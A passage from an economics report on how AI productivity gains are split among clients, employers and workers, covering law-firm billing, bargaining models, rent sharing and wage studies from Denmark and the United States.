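| 0.5 | $1.1 million | $0.6 million |
| 2 | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |

The firm keeps less than the full $2 million in all of these cases. The elasticity it should use depends on whether its rivals cut their prices too. If it cuts its price alone, it wins clients from rivals, so its sales may respond strongly. If all firms cut prices together, sales grow only if clients want more of the service overall.

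### Hourly bills

Law firms that bill by the hour can lose money by working faster. A case that takes 100 associate hours brings in $79,800 at $798 an hour. If AI cuts it to 80 hours, the bill falls by $15,960. The firm pays associates only about $4,440 for those 20 hours, and it saves that amount only if it employs fewer associates. The client saves 3.6 times that amount, a pass-through of about 360%.

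Some law firms say their hourly clients pay less when AI saves time. Two officials at Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, told Bloomberg Government for *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* that the firm charges these clients only for the hours it works.

A firm can avoid losing revenue by filling the 20 hours with other clients' work. If it finds enough, the speed-up raises its income, because it now handles more cases in the same hours. Otherwise it can raise its rate. To earn the old $79,800 from 80 hours, it would have to charge $997.50 an hour, 25% more than before.

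HRD reports that law firm associates' hourly rates have risen 33% since 2023, enough to cancel a time saving of 25%, and that partners' rates have risen 29%. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) reports a Citigroup survey of more than 200 firms. In the first nine months of 2025, their rates rose 9.6% and demand for legal work rose 1.9%. Their revenue grew 11.3%, nearly all of it from higher rates. With that rate increase, a client whose cases took 9% fewer hours than a year earlier would have paid about the same.

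These figures do not show that firms raised their rates because of AI. Lawyers' pay and other costs were also rising, and a firm with plenty of work can charge more with or without AI. Clients cannot tell from an hourly rate alone whether AI has saved them money, because they also need to know how many hours the same work would have taken before. Engelland (2026), in *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026*, reports that clients now want law firms to prove savings on specific cases, and that most firms lack the data to do so.

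### Clients ask for their share

The largest clients have begun to press harder. HRD reports that Morgan Stanley and Citigroup have told big law firms they want new payment arrangements, and that Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects to share in the gain. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, said that if AI had cut the hours on a case, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". Citigroup has started asking firms to bid for work and to explain their AI savings in their bids.

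Such requests are now routine on Wall Street. A restructuring partner told 9fin, a debt-market news service, that they come up in almost every pitch, although 9fin's sources said the talks were at an early stage and the discounts were hard to quantify. In a survey reported in Law360's *Clients Are Driving The AI Revolution In Law Firms*, 78% of in-house legal staff were encouraging their law firms to use generative AI, up from 63% a year earlier, and 65% expected it to reduce their spending on outside lawyers.

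The clearest case of a price cut comes from auditing. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG International, the accounting firm's umbrella body, asked its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it refused. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025.

AI may explain only part of that cut. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well. KPMG would be unusually hard to mislead about the work involved, since it performs audits itself and knows how long they take. Few other clients got a similar deal. A survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries it covered. KPMG told the Financial Times that AI systems also cost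 money to build and run and that their main effect on auditing would probably be better quality, and it may well give its own clients the same answer when they ask for a discount.

### Fixed fees

A client can agree to a fixed price for a whole case or a monthly subscription for regular work instead of paying by the hour. Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) also describes blended fees, where a client pays the same hourly rate for partners and associates. A firm that works faster still bills less for the same work under a blended rate, because the bill depends on hours.

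Under a fixed fee, the firm gets the benefit of working faster. If it agreed to do the 100-hour case for $79,800 and finishes in 80 hours, it collects the whole fee and can sell the other 20 hours elsewhere. Similarly, if a consulting firm quotes one price for a project and its staff finish in 25% less time, as the Boston Consulting Group consultants did on the shoe tasks, it keeps the gain for as long as clients keep paying the old price.

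The banks want competitive bids as well as fixed fees, so their request is less odd than it seems. Morgan Stanley's general counsel, Eric Grossman, told the Financial Times that by the end of 2026 the bank would put most of its outside legal work through competitive bidding, with fixed fees and similar arrangements. When law firms bid against each other, they have to base their prices on the fewer hours the work now takes. A client that fixes its fee for several years without seeking other bids may keep paying what the work cost before AI.

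Fixed fees are still uncommon for companies' legal work. Thomson Reuters, which sells software and information to lawyers, estimates that companies pay for as much as 90% of it by the hour. In a survey by the software company BigHand, reported in ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed*, 47% of law firms said clients had asked for alternatives to hourly billing more often in the past year. BigHand's legal market president was unsure whether firms were using them more often. In 2026, Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citigroup, had not yet seen a firm-wide shift but expected one, with fixed fees for routine work and hourly bills for complex work.

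Thomson Reuters argues that lower prices will bring law firms more work than they lose, because many in-house lawyers would send them more if it cost less. Revenue would hold up only if the elasticity of demand were at least 1, meaning that a 10% price cut brought in at least about 10% more work. That seems plausible for contract reviews that companies now skip to save money, but less so for lawsuits, since cheaper lawyers don't cause a company to be sued more often. Companies can also use AI to do the extra work themselves. In October 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), the legal software company Clio reported that AI was raising law firms' billable hours, while Everlaw, another legal software company, reported that in-house teams were using it to cut their spending on outside firms. Both can be true, since Clio's customers and Everlaw's survey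 may cover different kinds of legal work.

For now, clients' requests for lower fees are much better documented than actual cuts. A bank's lawyer who tells a newspaper that fees must fall is also negotiating. It would be premature for an employer in law or consulting to assume that it has already lost the gain, but unwise to count on today's rates for several more years.

### Extra sales without saved hours

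AI can also raise sales by doing work that nobody did before. The salary-based estimate of such a tool's value is zero because no worker saves any time. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments that a large international online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Prices were the same with and without AI.

The biggest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. The retailer had too few human agents and kept them for problems after a purchase, so shoppers who asked about a product beforehand got an automatic message that no customer service was available. For two months, the retailer gave the chatbot to about two thirds of 44,614 such shoppers, chosen at random. Those who got it spent 16.3% more than the others, averaging about $1.96 each instead of $1.68.

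The message may have annoyed some shoppers and made the chatbot look better than it was. In additional trials, sales with the chatbot were about the same as with human agents. When human agents took over the questions the chatbot could not resolve, shoppers spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

| Use of AI | What the retailer did before | Change in sales |
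|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before purchase | Sent an automatic "no service" message | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Translated the words only | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Used staff-written text, or none | +2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | Sent about 2,000 staff-written messages | +1.6%, within the range of chance |
| Rewriting titles of Google adverts | Used the sellers' titles | −4.5%, within the range of chance |

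The gains were largest where the retailer had done the least before. Product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for items whose existing text was under 50 words, and had no clear effect on the rest. Payroll savings can be a poor measure of AI's effects. For example, one or two employees used to spend several hours a month writing notifications, so saving all their time would be worth a few thousand dollars a year. AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages, which raised the share of shoppers who bought something by 3%, although the effect on total sales was too uncertain to measure.

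In all four uses with positive estimates, more shoppers bought something, but each buyer spent no more than usual. Buyers did not return more goods or leave worse ratings, which suggests that AI had not led them to buy things they did not want.

Fang and colleagues estimate that these four uses together add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per consumer per year. About half of that comes from better searches, an estimate with a statistical range of roughly $0.13 to $5.13. They also assume that a typical consumer asks the chatbot something every two months, that the effects last all year, and that the separate gains can be added together. These figures are for sales, not profit, so if the retailer made 10 cents on each extra dollar, $5 in sales would be worth 50 cents before the cost of the AI. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others were its consultants.

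The experiments also could not show what happens when other retailers install the same chatbots. Some of the extra sales may have come from competitors, who would try to win them back. Fang and colleagues leave open whether wider adoption would shrink the gains or lead people to buy more online overall.

### When every rival has the tool

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use a theoretical model to argue that rivals' gains from AI cancel out. They call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. In their model, customers spend a given total on an industry's products, and each firm's revenue is

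total spending × the firm's output ÷ the industry's output

Suppose ten firms sell 100 reports each, and clients spend a fixed $1 million on them in total, or $1,000 a report. If one firm produces 25% more with the same staff, it sells 125 of 1,025 reports and earns about $122,000, a gain of 22%. If all ten do the same, each still has a tenth of the market and earns $100,000, as before. The price falls to $800, and clients get 25% more reports for the same money.

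The result depends on total spending staying the same when the price falls, which means a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1. If clients responded more strongly to the lower price, the industry's revenue would grow and each firm would keep part of the gain. If they responded less, revenue would fall.

Most of the paper is about another effect, which comes from layoffs. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces them with AI and they do not find equally good jobs, they spend less. The firm keeps all the savings on pay but bears only its own share of the lost spending, which is 1/N if there are N equal firms. Its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore replaces more workers than would be best for the firms as a group, even if every manager can see what will happen.

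Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms. They assume that AI does a job for 30% of a worker's pay, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. For a $100,000 job, the firm that replaces the worker saves $70,000 a year, before the cost of fitting AI into its work. The industry loses $35,000 in sales, $5,000 of it at that firm and $30,000 across its six rivals.

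With those values, each firm replaces 65% of its workers, although all seven would earn the most if they stopped at 35%. If only one firm replaced 65%, it would gain about $21,100 a year for each worker it started with, or 21% of pay. When all seven do, each gains about $1,600 per original worker, or less than 2% of pay. A manager who saw only the first figure would think the salary-based estimate was about right.

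The weakest assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. Lawyers and their secretaries do not spend half their pay on legal services, so layoffs at law firms would barely reduce demand for lawyers. The argument about lost spending makes more sense for the whole economy, but only if many industries cut jobs at once and workers take a long time to find new ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this has not happened on the scale their model requires, and describe the problem as a vulnerability. They recommend a tax on automation to prevent it.

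The Red Queen effect occurs when competitors have the same tool and clients' budgets do not grow, even if no one is laid off. Many of the firms now buying AI assistants for their staff are in this situation.

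## How bargaining divides the gain between employer and worker

Customers may take part of the gain through lower prices, and the employer and its workers divide most of the rest. The salary-based estimate assumes that people who produce 25% more will keep working for the same pay. Whether they accept this depends on how easily they could find another job that pays as well, and how easily the employer could get the work done without them.

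### When employers compete for staff

In the textbook account of a competitive labour market, pay follows marginal revenue product, so workers end up with the gain. Suppose analysts cost $50 an hour and a tool lets each of them bring in $60 an hour. Firms with the tool earn $10 on each extra hour, so they compete to hire more analysts and bid pay up until an hour costs as much as it brings in. The bidding may stop well short of $60, because clients pay less as firms sell more work. If people in other jobs can easily become analysts, pay may hardly rise, and most of the gain goes to clients.

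An early adopter can keep the $10 for a while. Its analysts could still get only $50 elsewhere, so it doesn't need to pay them more until rivals buy the tool and start bidding for them.

Long-run American data give this account some support. Stansbury and Summers (2018) found in *Productivity and Pay* that, from 1973 to 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 extra points of growth in median and average compensation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, replied in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* that a small change in how the regressions treat unemployment substantially weakens some of the results. Even if the link is as strong as Stansbury and Summers think, it describes a whole economy over decades, while an employer deciding on an AI subscription wants to know about one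 firm over the next year or two.

The competitive account also doesn't imply that pay rises whenever output grows, because pay depends on what one more hour of work adds. If AI writes reports alongside analysts who write their own, doubling the number of AI reports adds nothing to what an analyst contributes. But if the analysts' job is to check the AI's reports, more reports make each hour of checking more valuable. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI and robots that could produce everything without people, Trammell concludes that output would rise greatly and the share of it paid as wages would fall greatly. Wages themselves could rise or fall.

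### When workers have few alternatives

People seldom leave a job over a small difference in pay, which gives employers monopsony power. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, trace this power to the time it takes to look for a job, people's different tastes in workplaces, and the small number of employers in some places. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, accept that the competitive account explains a great deal, but object to its assumption that identical work pays the same everywhere.

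Monopsony power doesn't necessarily let the employer keep the whole gain. In the earlier hiring example, the firm paid $50 for an hour worth $62.50, or 80% of its value. If a tool makes the hour worth 10% more, or $68.75, and the firm still pays 80% of the hour's value, pay rises to $55. Workers get $5 of the extra $6.25.

The employer keeps more of the gain if each further raise attracts fewer people than the last, because it then has less reason to keep raising pay. Kline's *Labor Market Monopsony* (2025) shows that the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers depends on this, and that researchers cannot tell from the share alone how far pay falls below the value of an hour's work. This weakens the argument in The Sling that employers' power explains developers' flat pay, because pay could also stay flat in a competitive market if many more people became able to do the work. To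 tell these explanations apart, researchers need to see how staff numbers changed along with pay.

A minimum wage can produce the outcome that the salary-based estimate assumes. Bassier and Budlender (2025), in *When do employers share?*, studied South African firms that paid the legal minimum. When these firms became more productive, their revenue rose but their wages and staff numbers did not. The minimum already made them pay more than they would have chosen to, so they could keep the gain without raising wages. A call centre that pays the minimum might likewise keep the gain from an AI assistant.

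Economists disagree about how much power employers have. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds many of the studies on this question unconvincing and cites newer research that finds only small gaps between pay and what workers bring in.

### A formula for the split

Bargaining models put numbers on the two sides' alternatives. If a worker produces more for this employer than she could earn elsewhere, both gain from staying together, and they have to divide the difference. The standard formula is

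pay = (1 − β) × outside option + β × worker's output value

The worker's bargaining power, β (beta), is the share she gets of the difference between what she produces and her outside option. If β is zero, she gets only her outside option, and if it is one, she gets everything she produces.

Suppose an analyst's output is worth $150,000 a year after other costs, she could earn $80,000 elsewhere, and β is 0.3. Her pay is 0.7 × $80,000 + 0.3 × $150,000, or $101,000. If a tool raises the value of her output by 10%, to $165,000, and nothing else changes, her pay rises to $105,500. She gets $4,500 of the extra $15,000, and the employer gets $10,500.

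Her outside option may also change, for example if the tool lets more people do her job and other employers offer less. If it falls to $70,000, her pay falls to $98,500, even though she produces more than before. A drop of more than about $6,400 in her outside option would eliminate her raise.

The employer has an alternative as well, which the simple formula sets to zero. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told Quartz that a junior lawyer who could once ask for 20% of what she billed might now get 10% of a larger amount, because "if you demand anything more, there's AI". Her pay falls unless her billings double. To include this in the formula, subtract what the employer could earn without the worker before dividing the rest:

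pay = outside option + β × (output value − outside option − employer's alternative)

If AI working alone could earn the employer $30,000 from the analyst's job, her pay is $96,500.

| Situation | Output value | Outside option | Pay | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $150,000 | $80,000 | $101,000 | $49,000 |
| Tool, outside option unchanged | $165,000 | $80,000 | $105,500 | $59,500 |
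| Tool, outside option falls | $165,000 | $70,000 | $98,500 | $66,500 |
| Tool, outside option rises 10% | $165,000 | $88,000 | $111,100 | $53,900 |
| Tool, AI alone could earn $30,000 | $165,000 | $80,000 | $96,500 | $68,500 |

The salary-based estimate of the employer's gain is 10% of $101,000, or $10,100. With the outside option unchanged, the formula gives $10,500. The two figures are close only because the salary-based estimate makes two errors that nearly cancel. It values the analyst's output at her pay, when the output is worth about 50% more, and it counts the whole increase in output as the employer's gain, when the employer keeps only 70%. In the other three cases, the employer gains between $4,900 and $19,500, which is from about half the salary-based estimate to nearly twice as much.

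Employers rarely need to cut salaries to pay less for the same work. Aaron Terrazas, formerly chief economist at Glassdoor, described less visible methods to Quartz: smaller benefits and bonuses, and more duties for the same salary.

### What firms shared before AI

Rent sharing is the extent to which pay rises when a firm does better. Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, reviewed studies that linked workers' pay to their employers' accounts. Most measured a firm's success by value added per worker, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, divided by the number of staff. Workers at a firm with 10% more value added per worker earned 0.5% to 1.5% more, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.15.

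For a worker who costs $100,000, that is $500 to $1,500 a year. If value added per worker at the example firm rose by the full 25%, raises would cost the firm $125,000 to $375,000, or 5% to 15% of the $2.5 million in the simple estimate. The analyst would get roughly $500 to $1,500 for 10% more output, instead of the $4,500 she gets with a β of 0.3.

Those studies may understate rent sharing, because a firm's value added changes for many reasons that would not lead it to raise pay. For a cleaner test, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, used American tax records to compare firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with similar firms whose first application was initially rejected. The two groups had been on similar paths before the decision. Most patents are worth little, so the study focused on the fifth of applications predicted to be most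 valuable.

A valuable patent raised the firm's surplus (pay plus operating profit) by about $12,400 per worker a year and average pay by about $3,700. Workers got about 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus, close to a β of 0.3, and the elasticity of pay with respect to surplus was 0.35. With a 29% share, workers at the example firm would get $725,000 of the $2.5 million.

The gain went mostly to people the firm already employed. Workers who were there when it applied for the patent, and who stayed, earned about $7,800 more a year, or 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker. Excluding anyone ever named as an inventor lowered the second figure to 48 cents. Most of the raises went to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, and men gained more than women. New recruits started on the same pay as before.

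These firms differ from the typical buyer of an AI assistant. The median one had 17 workers, and a patent gave it something its rivals could not copy. A firm that buys an AI assistant may have less to share, because its rivals can buy the same one. But rent-sharing studies compare one firm with another, so they also miss raises that every worker gets because all employers have started bidding more. The 5% to 15% range is a reasonable guess for the first year or two, while each firm is deciding raises on its own, but a poor guide to how much pay will rise once everyone has the tool.

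### Skills that workers can take with them

A worker's bargaining position depends partly on whether her new skill is useful elsewhere. An analyst who has learned to use ChatGPT well can do so for any employer that has it. If this makes her worth 10% more everywhere, her outside option rises to $88,000 and her pay to $111,100. If she has instead learned to use an in-house system built on the firm's own client files, her output at the firm still rises by 10%, but other employers have no reason to offer her more, and she earns $105,500.

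A general skill raises pay only while it is scarce. If any analyst can learn the tool in an afternoon, or if the speed comes from the tool rather than from skill in using it, a new hire would work just as fast. The employer could then replace the current analyst for only the cost of recruiting and training someone.

That cost gives workers with firm-specific knowledge some bargaining power, even though they cannot sell the knowledge elsewhere. Kline and colleagues estimate that replacing an experienced worker at the firms with patents cost about as much as a new hire earns in a year. They also estimate that experienced workers got about 73% of their replacement cost as extra pay. At that rate, an AI assistant that cut the replacement cost by $10,000 would reduce the extra pay by $7,300. This could happen in jobs like customer support, where AI helped novices most. But workers who know a firm's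 clients and files might become harder to replace if the firm's AI system only works well with people who have that knowledge.

### When a tool makes a scarce skill common

A tool can make an occupation more productive and still lower its pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025) show this in *Expertise* by comparing two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers automated. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

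| Occupation | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was reconciling accounts and solving problems, which fewer people can do, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, scanners and databases took over the pricing and record-keeping that had required training, leaving mostly counting and stocking shelves. More people could do the job, and pay fell.

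In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task takes by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone. Where the expertise required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk now gets through more work and employers need only so much of it.

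Neil Thompson gave MIT Sloan the more familiar example of taxi drivers, who used to need a detailed knowledge of the streets. Satellite navigation gave everybody that knowledge, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

An AI assistant could raise or lower pay. If it handles routine customer queries and leaves the difficult ones to people, support agents may become fewer and better paid. If it supplies the answers to the difficult ones, almost anyone can do the job, and the salary-based estimate of the employer's gain may be too low, because the employer gets the extra output and also pays less for each new recruit. Pay can take years to change, since it adjusts mainly through hiring.

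### Paying for care

AI may also change what kind of job a firm wants to offer. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA@LISER, models a firm that can see whether work succeeded but not how much effort went into it. Careful work always succeeds, and careless work sometimes does. The firm can pay only for success, but it cannot fine anyone for failure.

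This example uses made-up numbers that fit the model. Successful work is worth $150,000 a year to the firm, and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. The employee would need $40,000 to make up for the strain of working carefully and $25,000 for the strain of working carelessly. The employee could get the equivalent of $32,000 elsewhere, after allowing for strain.

To get careful work, the firm has to pay $75,000 for success. At that pay, the employee comes out $35,000 ahead whether they work carefully ($75,000 minus $40,000) or carelessly (80% of $75,000, minus $25,000), so any lower pay would make carelessness the better choice. The firm earns $75,000. If it accepted careless work, it could pay a flat $57,000, just enough to match the $32,000 the employee could get elsewhere, but it would earn only $63,000, so it offers the better-paid job.

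Now AI cuts the strain of careless work to $15,000 but that of careful work only to $35,000. At the old pay, the employee is better off working carelessly, and the firm would have to pay $100,000 to make care worthwhile again, leaving it with $50,000. It therefore accepts careless work, pays $47,000 and earns $73,000. The employee's pay has fallen by $28,000, and even counting the reduced strain, the employee is $3,000 worse off. The firm earns $2,000 less than it did before AI.

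The firm would rather keep AI out in this case but may not be able to, because staff can use a chatbot without anyone noticing. Any one employee is better off using it as long as pay stays the same. If many firms redesign their jobs this way, workers' outside options get worse, which makes other firms more likely to follow.

The result depends on AI saving more effort on passable work than on excellent work. If AI had reduced the strain of both by $10,000, the firm would still pay $75,000 for careful work, and the employee would keep the whole benefit. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most. This evidence is indirect because a weak worker may be trying hard. The firm in their model also has no way to check effort, while a real firm can review drafts or ask how an analyst reached a conclusion.

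In the model, AI's effect on pay depends heavily on what the employee could get elsewhere. If that were the equivalent of $60,000, the firm would pay $100,000 for careful work both before and after AI. The model therefore predicts that, mainly where other jobs are scarce, bonuses will shrink and pay will become more equal among people doing the same job. Fahn and colleagues did not test this prediction against pay records.

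### What collective agreements can change

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer (2024) of the Economic Policy Institute argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage, not technology, have held down American pay. Their remedy for AI is more bargaining power for workers, which means a higher β in the formula. With a β of 0.5, the analyst would get $7,500 of the extra $15,000 instead of $4,500. Workers who negotiate together also weaken the employer's alternative, because replacing all hundred analysts at once is much harder than replacing one.

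A union can also bargain over things other than pay. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists staffing, surveillance and working time. At the example firm, a 25% speed-up would let everyone finish the usual work in 32 hours instead of 40. If the staff took all eight saved hours off for the same pay, the firm would gain nothing. An agreement on a 36-hour week at the same pay would split the saved time equally. Output would rise by 12.5%, worth $1.25 million on the salary-based estimate, and everyone would get half a day off each week.

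Winning higher pay is risky because it gives the employer more reason to automate. Suppose an AI system could do the analyst's original job for $95,000 a year. The firm would save $6,000 by replacing her, but her pay would fall from $101,000 to $80,000, so together they would be $15,000 worse off. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* estimates, using American data from 1980 to 2016, that losses of this kind offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. A union that wants to protect its members' higher pay may also need an agreement on staffing.

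Some countries give employees a say in whether a firm adopts a tool. In Germany, staff-elected works councils have rights to be consulted and to make joint decisions about workplace technology. Fahn and colleagues show why a council might refuse a tool. If the employee in the example could get only $28,000 elsewhere, the switch to careless work would raise the firm's profit by $2,000 and leave the employee $7,000 worse off, so the firm's gain would be too small to compensate the employee. A refusal is harder to enforce against chatbots. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions, while staff at more than 90% were using personal AI tools for work.

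## What pay records show so far

The analyst in the bargaining example earned between $96,500 and $111,100 after her firm bought the tool, depending on what other options she and her employer had. Researchers have begun to look for such changes in real pay. In Denmark, chatbot users have had no larger raises than non-users. In the United States, estimates for jobs highly exposed to AI range from no difference to starting pay about 11% lower.

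### Chatbot users in Denmark

Denmark's national statistics office can survey any Dane by digital mailbox and match the answers to monthly tax records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used this system to invite 115,000 workers in late 2024 and got about 25,000 usable responses from 7,000 workplaces. The respondents worked in 11 occupations with high AI exposure: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 60% had used a chatbot for work.

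In December 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar people who did not use them and whose employers did not encourage them. Other users earned about 4% more. Both groups already earned that much more before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these gaps alone don't show that chatbots raised pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which counts only changes in the gap after that date. Economists had a similar argument in the 1990s about office computers. Computer users also earned more, largely because better-paid people were more likely to use computers.

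Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect of chatbots on earnings, hours and hourly wages was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Daily users did no better, nor did people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour on the days they used them. There was no clear change in any of the 11 occupations, including software developers, who mostly negotiate their own pay, and teachers, whose pay mostly follows central agreements.

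The workers keenest to use chatbots might have received raises anyway, so Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers by whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, regardless of whether they used one themselves. Encouragement raised the share who used chatbots by 36 percentage points but did not change earnings. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours and that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached their earnings. The 2026 version puts the average saving at 3.0%. For someone paid $100,000, a 2.8% time saving is a speed-up worth about $2,900 a year at that pay, and 3% to 7% of that would be a raise of roughly $90 to $200.

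An effect that small is far below what the tax records could detect, so the 2% limit is the firmer result. If users' pay had risen as much as their output, they would have earned about 3% more, which the 2026 version rules out. If they had received 29 cents of each extra dollar, as workers did at firms with valuable patents, the raise would have been about 0.8%. The usual estimates of rent sharing imply a raise of 0.1% to 0.4%. The study could not have distinguished these smaller raises from zero. It is good evidence that Danish workers did not get the whole gain, but it does little to show whether they got a tenth of it or a third.

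Marketers would make a better test because they saved 6.1% of their hours, compared with 0.7% for teachers. But the estimates for single occupations are less precise, and in the 2025 version they generally ruled out only changes larger than 6%.

Among users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and 29% did more of the task the chatbot had sped up. Only 7% took more breaks and 6% took more leisure. People could give more than one answer. These figures suggest that few Danish users keep the saved time for themselves. However, the figures count people rather than hours, and workers may not admit to longer breaks, even in a government survey.

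Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers did promote them. Roughly a third of these new tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils who had used one. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it looking for homework written by AI, the school is no better off.

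Humlum and Vestergaard also checked whether workplaces that encouraged chatbots had changed their staffing. They found no difference in how total hours changed compared with other workplaces, and ruled out effects above 2%. Wage bills were also flat. Young workers' share of jobs fell in several of the 11 occupations, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. If 60% of staff save 3% of their hours, the total saving is 1.8% of all hours, so even a workplace that cut its payroll by the full amount might not have stood out.

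### Raises for people who changed occupation

After ChatGPT's release, Danish users did become more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, though the two groups had moved at similar rates before. By December 2024 the difference was equivalent to about four full-time workers in every hundred. It was clearest among people who had moved into IT support and, less strongly, office work, where newcomers can often choose their own tools and need no formal qualification. There was no clear difference in accounting or teaching, which require years of study.

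Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes employed at both dates. This gap may not reflect the value of AI skills in a new job, because most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation. People often change jobs for higher pay even when AI isn't involved, so a fairer test would compare users who moved with non-users who moved. Only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving into better-paid occupations. The direction of cause is also unclear, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. Chatbots may help people change occupation, or people who have just changed may find chatbots especially useful.

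Staff who stayed with their employer got no visible raise, so a firm that keeps its people pays nothing extra. A firm that recruits from outside may eventually have to pay more, because candidates may expect a raise for moving.

### Apollo's estimate for the United States

Edlich and Slok (2026) concluded in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that American employers are already keeping the gains from AI. Both work for Apollo Global Management, an asset manager that may have money at stake in how AI affects company profits.

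The study used average pay, adjusted for inflation, in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured AI exposure with the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the share of an occupation's tasks that people have been observed doing with Anthropic's AI tools. It counted an occupation as highly exposed if that share, weighted by task importance, was at least half. Only 11 occupations qualified, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers, market research analysts and financial analysts.

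According to Edlich and Slok, real pay growth in these jobs was 6.7 percentage points lower than in other jobs after 2023, while employment did not clearly change. They infer that firms are taking the gain by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

The 6.7% gap depends heavily on the 50% cutoff that Edlich and Slok used. The gap was 1.9% with a cutoff of 40% and 1.7% with a cutoff of 60%, and they could not distinguish the 1.7% from zero. They see a gradient in these results, in which stricter definitions pick out more strongly affected jobs, but the strictest definition gave the smallest gap.

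Their appendix, which lists the change in real pay for each occupation between 2022 and 2024, also casts doubt on the figure. On a simple average, pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, a gap of 1.3 points. But pay rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the exposed workers. When each occupation is weighted by its number of workers, real pay in the exposed occupations rose by about 0.8%.

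The rest of the 6.7% must come from 2023 or 2025, or from a gap that opened before ChatGPT. The method compares average pay in 2023 to 2025 with average pay in 2015 to 2022. If pay in the exposed jobs had been falling behind by 1.2% a year since 2015, the method would produce a gap of about 6.6% even if AI had no effect.

It is unclear what the 6.7% measures. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, but none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar. At least some of their calculations must therefore have used the exposure score, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of a yes-or-no definition of exposure. If the main one did too, 6.7% is the difference between an occupation in which people do every task with AI and one in which they do none. The 11 exposed occupations have an average score of 0.63 and all 321 have an average of 0.17, so the gap between them would be only about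 3%.

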